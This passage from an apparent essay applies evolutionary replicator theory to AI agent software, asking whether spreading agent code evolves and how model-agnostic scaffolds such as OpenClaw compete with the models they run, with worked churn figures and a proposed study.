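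A program can also spread without evolving. Boudry and Friederich place most computer viruses at the edge of Darwinian evolution because some leave more copies than others but nothing generates new variants. The same may be true of these demonstrations. According to *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a forum discussion of a related experiment, the copied agent code was supposed to stay fixed, and participants were still only predicting spread outside the laboratory. Evidence of evolution would have to show that the text changed, that later copies inherited the change, and that it affected how far they spread.

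### Scaffolds that outlast their models

The interests of two parts can also diverge without an attacker or harm to the owner. A scaffold that accepts any model benefits when owners can change models easily, but each model benefits when its users stay.

Suppose that 5% of the owners using model A switch to a different model each month and never come back. If their scaffold works only with A, those who switch have to abandon both, and after a year 54% of the original owners still have the scaffold and the model. If the scaffold works with any model, all the owners can keep it, while A's share still falls to 54%. Easy switching may also lead more owners to leave A. If 8% leave each month, A's share after a year is 37%, 17 points lower than with the scaffold that works only with A, and all the owners can still keep the scaffold.

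By Cosmides and Tooby's definition of coreplicons, the scaffold and model A conflict here, because what spreads one reduces the other. But the scaffold doesn't conflict with models in general, since it needs some model to run and A's rivals gain what A loses. Owners also benefit if they can move to something cheaper or better, so one replicator can gain at another's expense without going against the interests of the people who copy them.

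When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and retired Opus 4, OpenClaw owners who used those models had a reason to switch models but no reason to uninstall OpenClaw.

O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* expects competition to move from models to the context around them as models become more alike. It compares the separation of model, harness and context to the way the Apache web server separated the server from the applications running on it. But if parts are easy to exchange, a scaffold is easy to replace too. An owner can move a persona and a set of rules out of OpenClaw almost as easily as they can put a new model into it. O'Reilly suggests that even agent skills may fall out of use, as the programming languages Perl and PHP did when people found something they preferred.

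The domestication view explains why a scaffold like OpenClaw accepts many models, since its developers decided that it should. It doesn't show whether people keep the scaffold for that feature. They may keep it because it is free, because it works with Telegram or because their friends use it. When a popular model is retired, researchers could test this by comparing owners who had used it in a scaffold that accepts many models with similar owners who had used it in a scaffold tied to one company, and counting how many in each group still had the same scaffold a month later.
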